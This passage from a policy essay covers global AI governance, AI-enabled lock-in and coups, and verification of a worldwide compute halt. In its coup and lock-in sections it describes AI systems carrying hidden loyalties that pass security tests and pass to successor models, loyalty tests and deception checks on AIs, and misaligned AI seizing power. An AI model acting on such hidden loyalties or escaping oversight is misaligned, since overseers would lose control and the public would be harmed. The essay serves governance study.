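The United States objects more on grounds of sovereignty and national advantage. In his September 2026 speech to the UN, Trump said the country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said the United States led China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, and that he would not stifle AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also promised to be "very careful", so he did not rule out oversight at home. The next day Altman and Amodei, who run two of the leading American AI companies, asked the UN Security Council for more international cooperation.

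Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence" and open a channel for reporting incidents. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology official, then wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he said the United States rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". The US government had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. It is therefore willing to talk and exchange warnings, but not to let an international body restrict American developers.

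Neither man set out a detailed argument. The best argument for their position is probably that American voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but could not remove an international council. The country leading in AI also has the most to lose from common rules.

An American lead over China is no protection against an artificial superintelligence that obeys nobody, and may be a reason to build one sooner. The 96% of the world's people who are not American have no vote in American elections. If the United States gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would become the central authority, whatever it had said about global governance. Kant's universal monarchy begins this way, when one power outgrows the rest. People who oppose a world government because they fear concentrated power should fear this outcome almost as much.

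### What opponents would rely on instead

The traditional alternative to a central authority is a balance of power, in which states combine against any country that threatens to dominate the others. States have usually had years to do this, since armies take time to build. If one country went from AGI to ASI in a few months, its rivals might not be able to respond in time.

A balance of power also does little to prevent accidents. Suppose that each of *n* developers has an independent 5% chance of losing control of an ASI. The chance that at least one of them does so is

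1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is 5% for one developer, about 23% for five and about 40% for ten. The real risks would not be independent, since developers use similar methods and learn from one another's mistakes. But the calculation shows the cost of dispersing power. Adding leaders to Forethought's joint project made a takeover less likely because all of them had to agree to it, whereas a single careless developer can cause an accident.

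*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a faster form of balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world with AI has good reason to stop it, because the state would lose out if the rival succeeded and might be destroyed if the rival lost control of the AI. It could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. If every state expects this response, none should try to dominate. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see enough of their AI work to avoid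 attacking by mistake.

Under nuclear deterrence, a state can wait until it is attacked and then retaliate, but a state that wants to prevent ASI has to act before its rival finishes building it, so it needs to know how close the rival is. At the speeds given earlier, 100,000 H100s would take about four months to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which might leave time to find and sabotage it. The state would have much less warning if the decisive progress came from existing models improving algorithms inside an ordinary-looking data centre. It could be too late if it waited for proof, but acting on suspicion could start a war between nuclear powers.

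The plan also needs much of the monitoring that a treaty would provide. MIRI's draft agreement permits sabotage too, but under shared rules and with inspectors to check compliance. Without such an agreement, each government decides for itself when to attack.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that when defence is easy, people can protect themselves and have less need for a powerful ruler to do it for them. His 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" proposes speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, rather than slowing all technology. Examples include software that is much harder to hack, air filters and rapid vaccines against engineered diseases, and tools that help people judge information without a central censor. He calls this approach "d/acc", in which the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential and *acc*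 for acceleration.

Some American policymakers have similar preferences. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, takes seriously the possibility that superintelligence will arrive soon, according to Wiblin (2025). But he considers most current proposals for governing it premature, and favours several layers of technical defence and private governance.

Better defences would be useful under all four positions, and most require no agreement between rivals. They seem most likely to work against criminals and terrorists who use AI. It is much less clear what would defend people against an ASI, which might find weaknesses that nobody had thought to protect. Defences such as new ventilation in old buildings can also take years to install, while an attacker may need only one gap.

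Buterin seems to accept that defence may not be enough. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested making AI companies and users liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Large AI chips would need authorization every week from three international bodies, and would stop if any of them refused. Buterin designed this to avoid giving any one body control, but most of the world would still have to agree on who should have the power to stop the chips.

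## How AI could help rulers take power and keep it for good

Supporters and opponents of a world authority mostly agree that it could become tyrannical. They disagree mainly about whether anyone could then remove it. No dictatorship has yet proved permanent, so the answer depends on what ended past ones and whether those causes would still operate in a world state with advanced AI.

### How autocracies have ended

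Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, traced 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some point between 1946 and 2010. By a regime they mean the rules, written or not, that decide which group supplies the leaders and who can constrain them. A regime can therefore survive its leader, as Egypt's did when Anwar Sadat was murdered and Hosni Mubarak replaced him. Dictators lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. About 2% of monarchies collapsed each year, against about 13% of military regimes.

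Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes in dictatorships led to democracy, and more than half of the regimes that collapsed gave way to another autocracy. In personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments, 69% of ousted leaders faced exile, prison or death. That danger would strongly tempt such a ruler to use any technology that made him harder to remove.

Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, studied how more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies, ended between 1789 and 2016. The two most common causes were coups and changes that the people in power guided themselves, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Wars between states ended more regimes than popular uprisings did. But uprisings' share of autocrats' exits rose from 4% during the Cold War to 12% afterwards, while coups declined, according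 to Good Authority's *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*.

Most of these endings require somebody inside the regime to disobey or change their mind. A coup needs officers who will turn on their leader, and an uprising usually needs soldiers who will not crush it. During the Arab Spring of 2011, mass protests brought down rulers only where the armed forces, or large parts of them, defected. The main exception is foreign conquest, which can end a regime even if everyone inside it stays loyal. A world government would have no foreign states to threaten it, and it might be able to use AI systems that never disobey to carry out its orders.

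### Caplan on a world without outsiders

The economist Bryan Caplan examined how totalitarian states end in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Such states try to remake human behaviour through an all-embracing ideology, police terror and control of the economy. In his view, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and Maoist China could all have remained totalitarian for much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was secure even while millions of people starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it.

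He thinks the new leaders had lost faith largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can try to keep its future leaders from seeing this by cutting the country off, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But an isolated country stops learning from others, and may eventually fall so far behind that foreigners can overthrow its regime at little risk.

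The officials of a totalitarian world government would know of no freer country, and the government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. The danger for its rulers would be secession, because each new country might liberalize and make the others look bad. Caplan thinks a world divided between a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the world of the twentieth century.

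Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5%. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that such a government was probably more likely than most people think. He also gave estimates that depend on what else happens:

- If the number of independent countries does not fall, the chance is 0.1%.
- If the number falls to one, it is 25%.
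- If genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, it is 3% if people remain free to make their own reproductive choices, and 10% if governments regulate the technology extensively.

Caplan calls these numbers guesswork. Much of the jump from 0.1% to 25% follows from the definition, since there can hardly be a totalitarian world government while the world has as many countries as it does now, so the jump is a weaker argument against world government than it looks. The 25% is more informative, because it means that even Caplan, who strongly opposes world government, thought a single world state would probably not become a lasting totalitarian one. An article on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, recommends his chapter and gives a similar guess, that a world government would have far less than a 50% chance of turning totalitarian within a century or two.

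A one-in-four chance is still very high for a disaster that Caplan suggests might be worse than extinction. His estimate also leaves out milder dictatorships. A world government that was corrupt and unelected but not totalitarian might be just as hard to remove, and Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments have been more durable than totalitarian ones.

Caplan, writing long before today's AI, expected better surveillance to help totalitarian regimes little, because the real threat to them came from secret sceptics inside the ruling party. He worried more about brain scans that could expose those sceptics. Bostrom had suggested that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest. In a footnote, Caplan said he thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. Chinese companies have followed American ones quickly,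 which supports him so far, but an intelligence explosion could make even a short lead decisive.

A world government created to prevent ASI might become worse at noticing danger if it turned totalitarian. Caplan points out that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and he attributes such failures partly to officials' fear of reporting bad news. But totalitarian regimes were good at anything they could achieve by brute force. Caplan accepts that if humanity really were doomed without decisive action, a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil, though he doubts that people who predict doom are usually right.

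### How AGI could preserve a regime

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They mainly discuss whether this is feasible and say much less about how likely anyone is to do it. Their argument requires only AI that can do every task as well and as cheaply as a person, not ASI.

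To last, an institution must first preserve its purpose. Written records help, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. An AGI that had learned the founders' views in great detail could answer such questions, and the institution could store that AGI unchanged. Copying protects against random errors. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of corruption. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, it will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and with five copies about once in 100,000. If it spreads the copies around the world, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

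An institution that wants to keep power for good needs servants who share its purpose. Today's rulers depend on people who also want other things, such as money, status and survival. An institution with AGI could instead give every essential job to AI systems, from commanding the army to producing energy. The army would then have no human officers to stage a coup, and a general strike would not stop the power stations.

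AI systems might themselves change as they learned about the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several ways to prevent this:

- The institution could regularly reset its AIs to an earlier version that it had tested thoroughly.
- For an important decision, it could start up many fresh copies of the original AI, give them the facts in different orders, and compare their answers.
- AIs that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and block any catastrophic action.
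- It could run copies through simulated crises to see whether they stayed loyal, and inspect their internal computations for signs of deception.

If an argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could keep it from them. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy or even all technological progress. Caplan similarly thought a totalitarian world state could stagnate without losing power.

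Finally, the institution would have to control its subjects. The most extreme method would be to assign an AI to watch each person all the time. Finnveden and his co-authors estimated in 2022 that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person would have cost nearly $88,000 a year, and watching 8 billion people about $700 trillion, or roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. At the fastest of those rates, watching one person would cost about $290 a year after ten years, around twice the price at which Bostrom thought his surveillance tags would become affordable. The three authors expect far less surveillance to be enough, since the institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

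They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if people did not age. This is some evidence against Caplan's emphasis on succession, at least for ordinary dictators, who usually lose power before old age becomes a problem. But if AI prevented coups and revolts, death would become a much larger share of the remaining danger to a ruler, and AI might also help postpone it.

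### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that people can make AGI reliably loyal, which nobody yet knows how to do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a ruler would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do, because the AI would only need to be about as capable as a human, and a ruler without competitors could accept slow and expensive safety methods. They consider the arguments about storing goals and defeating outsiders solid, but are less sure that an institution could keep its AIs loyal and prevent every kind of drift.

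If AI loyalty is impossible, the world is not necessarily safer. In their view, the most likely alternative is that misaligned AI systems end up in charge, and everyone loses power, including human rulers.

They also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. A world government that controlled all the major armies would meet this assumption, but an ordinary national dictatorship would not, even if its police and soldiers were all machines, because another country could still defeat it.

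Identical copies may also be less reliable than the storage calculation suggests. Majority voting works when errors are independent, but if every soldier and censor runs on the same model, one hidden flaw could affect them all at once. Finnveden and his co-authors name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty here, because a hack might do more damage where power is centralized. This is a weakness, although a regime might survive many failed attacks and repair the flaws each one exposed.

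Stability is not always bad. The same methods could protect elections, basic rights or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, and an institution could resist every change except those made by democratic vote. A government might also become permanent gradually, by first securing its power for a few decades and then using that time to secure it for centuries. In that case, there might be no single moment when people could see that they were about to lose the ability to change it.

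### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. In the past, anyone attempting this needed the help of many people, some of whom might refuse. The paper describes ways AI could make that help unnecessary.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. This might begin for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or competing with a foreign army. If the systems followed even illegal orders, the leader could use them to cancel an election or arrest the opposition, and no human soldier would be able to object.

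The people who run an AI project could also give their systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test, then carry out a coup after the army deployed them. If AI did most of the work of building new AI, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors, including those that other institutions bought. The government might therefore not discover that it lacked control of its own forces until it tried to use them.

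A few people in a company, a ministry or an international project might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could set millions of copies to work on weapons, strategy, persuasion and hacking while everyone else had only older models.

A coup may not look like one at first. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a leader can make each step so ambiguous that most people find it safest to do nothing. Subordinates who resist take a large personal risk and have little chance of stopping something their superiors support. The post also warns against being reassured by the record of rich democracies. Argentina was among the world's richest countries before its long run of coups, and Chile was a stable democracy until 1973. There are few cases, so the conclusion depends a lot on whether one counts events such as France's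 quasi-legal change of regime in 1958.

None of these methods requires a world government. A president or the head of an AI company could use them in a single country, and could use the arms race that a world authority is supposed to end as an excuse to automate the army quickly and in secret. A national coup would leave foreign rivals in place at first. But if it happened in the country that led in AI, the people behind it might go on to dominate the world, as the first project to build AGI might.

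A simple calculation shows why general arguments do not settle which arrangement is more dangerous. Suppose that a world authority has a 5% chance of capture, and that whoever captured it would have an 80% chance of keeping power for good. The risk of permanent tyranny is then

0.05 × 0.80 = 4%.

Now suppose that there is no world authority, and that somebody has a 20% chance of seizing a leading country with AI, a 25% chance of then dominating the world, and the same 80% chance of keeping power. The risk is

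0.20 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 4%.

The inputs are invented, and small changes to them can tip the result toward either side. Opponents of a world authority need to believe that an AI-enabled coup in one country would probably stay there, or that a world authority would be much easier to seize than assumed here. Supporters need to believe that a world authority could be much harder to capture than the governments and companies that lead in AI now.

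Anyone attempting such a coup would also risk losing control of the AI. In a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argued that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep those systems under control at the same time. A misaligned AI could use this to seize power for itself. The risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes an attempted coup more dangerous for everyone else.

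### How a lower rate of collapse adds up

Small changes in the yearly chance of collapse make an enormous difference over long periods. If a regime has the same chance *r* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is

(1 − r)ᵗ,

and the time by which half of such regimes will have collapsed is

ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − r).

| Yearly chance of collapse | Half have collapsed after | Survive a century | Survive a millennium |
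|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 5 years | About 1 in a million | Practically none |
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | About 1 in 600 million |
| 0.2% | 350 years | 82% | 14% |
| 0.02% | 3,500 years | 98% | 82% |

The top two rates are the ones Geddes and colleagues found for military regimes and monarchies. To get from 2% to 0.02%, a world government with AI would have to eliminate 99% of the risk of collapse. If quarrels within the ruling family caused a tenth of all collapses, and the government could stop coups, revolts and foreign invasions but not those quarrels, the rate would fall only to 0.2%. At that rate, most such governments would collapse within a thousand years, though several generations might spend their whole lives under one first.

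Assuming that regimes break down at a constant rate is convenient but may mislead, because they tend to fall in waves. Djuve and colleagues found that between 1% and 5% of regimes broke down each year from 1880 to the First World War, but about 20% did in 1848, a year of revolutions. A government could look very secure for decades and then face several kinds of trouble at once. But revolutions also spread from one country to another, and it is unclear what would start such a wave in a world with only one state.

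The rate also depends on what counts as a collapse. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran's monarchy from 1925 to 1979 as one regime, while Djuve and colleagues think the invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953 each began a new one. For the countries and years both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes, and Geddes and colleagues count 487 autocratic regimes and democratic periods. Using the longer list would give a much higher rate of collapse for the same history.

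Collapse may also just replace one tyrant with another. If a world dictatorship had a 2% chance of falling each year, but another dictatorship took its place half the time, the chance of escaping dictatorship would be only 1% a year. The cumulative chance of escape would then reach one half after 69 years instead of 34.

Uncertainty about the rate matters even more. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a world government's yearly chance of collapse would be 2% or 0.02%. Its chance of lasting a millennium is the average of the survival chances at those two rates, which is about 41%, and nearly all of that comes from the lower rate. Averaging the rates first gives a yearly chance of 1.01%, which would wrongly put the chance of lasting a millennium at about 1 in 26,000. People who think AI would probably not make tyranny permanent should still take the danger seriously, unless they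 are confident that it wouldn't.

Finally, the rate could change as a regime ages. A regime might become more secure each year if it used its first decades to improve its AI, or less secure if it depended on a single ruler who was growing old. No government has ever ruled the whole world with AGI, so the figures in the table show only what would follow from each assumption.

### Comparing the three kinds of lock-in

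The table compares a permanent ruler with the other two kinds of lock-in, an unstoppable race and an unrepealable ban.

| What is locked in | What holds it in place | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| A race to ASI | Each competitor's fear that the others will continue | An enforceable agreement, a frightening accident, or somebody's victory |
| A ruler | Loyal AI and the absence of foreign rivals | The ruler's own choice, or a flaw in the AI |
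| A ban on ASI | Vetoes over repeal, and the force that deters violations | The members' consent, or successful cheating |

Some definitions of lock-in would exclude the race. According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel defined lock-in in 2021 in terms of a singleton run by AGI whose values never change. By that standard, competing companies have not locked anything in. But the outcome of the race could be permanent, and *AGI and Lock-in* counts human extinction as lock-in. The race is the most urgent of the three because it is the only one that has already begun, although people still have several ways to stop it. They would have no way to stop a dictator who already controlled a loyal army of machines.

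A mistaken ban on ASI would probably do the least harm. People would miss cures and wealth that a safe ASI might have provided, and over thousands of years that loss could be immense. But they would still be alive, and they could still govern themselves in other matters and argue for repeal. Human institutions have also rarely enforced anything for thousands of years. A ban would last much longer if AI systems enforced it without human discretion, and it would be much more dangerous if its enforcers used their powers for other purposes.

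The timing of a halt therefore matters a great deal. If states stopped before anyone built AGI, and the ban also bound its enforcers, no government would have the loyal artificial workforce that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. The enforcing authority could still become oppressive, as Stalin's and Mao's governments did without AI, but it would have to rely on human soldiers and officials. A world authority that kept AGI for itself and banned it for everyone else would be far more likely to last. This is a strong reason to prefer a ban that binds everyone over a monopoly, if such a ban is feasible.

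### Evidence that would change the balance

If alignment research made AI reliably obedient, an ASI would be less likely to escape control, but a ruler could trust it to replace his army. If AI systems kept acquiring unintended goals, dictators would have less use for them and the case for a halt would be stronger. It would help to know whether auditors can find a secret loyalty that a skilled developer has built into an AI, because if they usually cannot, any company, country or world authority that holds the most capable AI becomes harder to trust.

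The risk also depends on how much force still requires human consent. An army that uses AI to plan its supplies can still mutiny, but one that consists mainly of autonomous weapons may not be able to. The size of the leading developer's advantage matters too, because a coup in one country is less likely to become a world dictatorship if several countries have AI of similar quality.

Data on existing autocracies could eventually show whether AI makes them last longer. Researchers would have to compare similar countries, because Djuve and colleagues found that regimes are more likely to break down where incomes are low, growth is slow, or the system is partly democratic. Even a decade of data may be too little. Among fifty autocracies with a yearly collapse rate of 2%, about ten would collapse in a decade. If AI halved the rate, about five would, and chance alone could easily produce a difference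 of that size.

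## How much power it takes to enforce a worldwide halt

A ban that also applied to its enforcers would be safer than a monopoly on AGI, but it could still become oppressive if enforcing it took sweeping powers. Supporters of a treaty think inspectors could focus on large data centres and a few chip factories. Opponents expect that inspectors would soon have to watch small companies and researchers, and eventually private computers, which would give the treaty much of the reach of a world government. Who is right depends mostly on how much computing power it takes to build a dangerous AI and how quickly that amount falls.

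### What inspectors can find today

The supply chain for AI chips has bottlenecks beyond Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and TSMC also dominates the final step, packaging the memory and processor together. Because there are so few suppliers, states could halt production of new chips if inspectors were unable to track the chips.

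Inspecting a data centre that its owner has declared also looks feasible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report written largely at the American research organization RAND, describes six overlapping layers of checks. The measures it discusses include cameras, records from data centre suppliers, and reviews of building plans to check for hidden rooms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would first have to build and install special verification hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), ordinary inspections could start now but take a lot of labour, and the strictest audits, designed to catch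 an operator who is deceiving the inspectors, are not yet feasible.

Hidden data centres are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines what would reveal sites of different sizes.

| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
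| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost nothing, since everything fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test on satellite images, a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. The sample was small and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. They conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

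Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, which is 34 times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. So a treaty signed today could make large-scale cheating difficult and risky, but it could not rule out that some government was doing it.

### How far sixteen chips can get

MIRI's draft would leave groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. At 40% utilisation, sixteen of them perform

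16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

They would need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations, the point at which a developer must ask for approval. The ban begins at 10²⁴ operations, which would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate one week and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and an 8-bit format that doubles the chip's speed.

Under either set of assumptions, someone with a small unregistered group of chips could easily break the reporting rule but would need a very long time to break the ban. Inspectors can leave small groups of chips alone because the ban's threshold is a hundred times higher than the reporting threshold.

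### How quickly the gap closes

If better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given capability by a factor of *k* each year, a gap of size *G* closes after

ln G ÷ ln k years.

Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual reduction in the computation needed to train a given model. At that rate, the requirement falls a hundredfold in ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would then take only 10²², and the owner of sixteen unregistered H100s could train it in 18 days.

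The newest direct estimate is much higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho guessed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the factor is about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Ho includes gains from later stages of training, which earlier estimates mostly missed. A more recent comparison, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still relies on older figures, including an estimate that the computing power needed halves every 8.4 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a factor of 60 by giving some levels of capability more weight than others, though the median in the same data is 16.

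| Estimate | Yearly factor | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, low end | 2 | 6.6 years |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 2.7 | 4.7 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Ho, best guess | 10 | 2.0 years |
| Ho, high end | 50 | 1.2 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 years |

Ho himself calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The calculation also assumes that progress continues at a constant rate during a halt, that small training runs benefit as much as large ones, and that danger begins at 10²⁴ operations. If it began at 10²⁶, the gap would be ten-thousandfold and take twice as long to close.

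The assumption about small runs is the most doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training gets larger. One was the switch from an older design to the transformer. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a cap on computing power would also slow the algorithmic progress that makes the cap less effective. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10²³.

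Ho thinks much of the remaining progress came from better training data, some of it written by other AI models. In a related method called distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power. If a halt left today's models in use, developers would still have plenty of large models to imitate.

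As a job takes fewer operations, it also needs fewer chips. If Ho's best guess is right, a job that needs 10,000 H100s today would need only 100 in two years, and would fit in a shipping container instead of a building that satellites can recognize. At the threefold rate, the same change would take a little over four years.

### Whom the enforcers would have to control

To keep up, states would have to lower the thresholds. The officials who choose the new numbers would gain power over developers, since they could make a legal project illegal overnight. Regulators normally have this kind of power, and MIRI's draft gives both the United States and China a veto over its use.

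Lower thresholds would require inspecting many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts. With one American and one Chinese inspector at each, the inspectorate would grow from at most 2,650 people to at least 20,000. States could avoid most of this increase by moving chips into large data centres and letting the owners use them remotely. But somebody would still have to search for undeclared groups of chips, and millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much electricity as a site with 100 chips. Governments would need access to electricity records and the right to enter business premises and universities. Foreign inspectors would want the same access, because no government would trust a rival to search its own territory.

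Chips in different places can also train a model together over the internet. The largest such runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, but still use about a thousand times less computing power than the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That gap is reassuring if only the largest runs are dangerous, but much less so for a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which the biggest network in 2025 was fast enough to reach in about 13 days. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious traffic patterns, although a competent adversary might disguise them. This would give intelligence agencies a reason to monitor the connections of people who had never owned an AI chip.

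Restricting research would require controlling people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the ideas behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of these ideas with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s provide half the computing power that the draft would leave unmonitored. Testing whether an idea works at a larger scale takes many more chips, so inspectors could catch some projects at that stage, but they would have to watch the researchers to catch them earlier.

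Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce restrictions on research. Some go well beyond the interviews and whistleblower protections in MIRI's draft. They include sting operations in which agents pretend to recruit for a secret project, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, reviews of papers before publication, and secure offices where phones are banned. The agency that defined restricted research would gain power over scientists, universities and publishers. Scher warns that officials could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. MIRI's draft increases that risk by restricting any research that would undermine verification, which might include a study showing that the inspectors' methods don't work.

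Inspectors would need the most power if existing models could do AI research by themselves. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. The usual proposal is for software to scan users' requests and the model's answers, and to report anything that looks like forbidden research. Whoever ran that software would gain power over everyone who uses AI. This comes close to the monitoring that Thiel fears, though it would be narrower than Bostrom's panopticon because it would cover only what people typed into AI systems.

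### States outside the agreement

Under MIRI's draft, members could refuse to sell AI chips to countries that had not joined, and could also stop them from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. The United States and China would gain the most from this, because they could decide together which countries may have advanced computing. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

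If they failed, members could turn to sabotage and bombing, which MIRI's draft allows. Bombing might work while training needs a large building with its own electricity substation, because an attacker can find and destroy the building without governing the country. It would be nearly useless against a hundred chips in a container that nobody can locate. To find those chips, the attackers would need local police, informants and the power to search homes and offices. If the government would not cooperate, they would have to replace it or occupy the country. The draft forbids both, so members would have to choose between breaking the treaty's limits and letting the project continue.

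A treaty is most likely to turn into something like a world government when it has to enforce a worldwide halt. Stricter inspections alone would not turn it into one, as long as states kept their armies and did most of the policing themselves. But they could leave many countries with intrusive police forces, each checking on the others. It might matter little to people living under these forces that the police answered to a national government rather than a world government.

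Stopping a dangerous AI that could copy itself from one computer to another would require even more drastic action. Barnett mentions a RAND study of extreme responses, such as shutting down the internet or damaging electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. These measures might still fail, and carrying them out would give a few military commanders power over almost everyone's communications.

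### Whether early action would need less intrusion

Supporters of a halt accept much of this and conclude that states should act soon. They argue that if researchers stop looking for more efficient methods, the thresholds can stay where they are and inspectors can continue to ignore small groups of chips. Barnett and Scher both make versions of this argument. Both work at MIRI, which supports a halt, so the difficulties they admit deserve more weight than their optimism about avoiding them.

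Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Suppose that it fell to 10%, and that without a ban the computing power needed would fall tenfold a year. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, the yearly factor would become

10^0.1 ≈ 1.26,

and the hundredfold gap would take 20 years to close instead of two. But the remaining researchers might drop their least promising projects and duplicate less of one another's work. If progress depended on the square root of effort, the factor would be

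10^√0.1 ≈ 2.07,

and the gap would close in a little over six years.

Hidden chips also wear out. If half of them failed every two years and nobody could replace them, their number would fall by about 29% a year. The most capable model that cheaters could train with them would get worse over time, as long as efficiency improved by less than a factor of 1.41 a year. The first assumption about research meets this condition and the second does not. Research limits could therefore keep enforcement fairly stable for decades or merely delay its growth by a few years, depending on how much they slow efficiency gains, which nobody has measured. A cap on computing power also gives people working in secret a reason to look for methods that need less of it.

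The reply is also weak because research limits are themselves among the most intrusive measures on the list. But they would affect far fewer people than a search for every small group of chips. Scher puts the number of people who can advance frontier AI at thousands or tens of thousands. Closely supervising 20,000 specialists would be a serious loss of freedom for them, but it is very different from supervising everyone.

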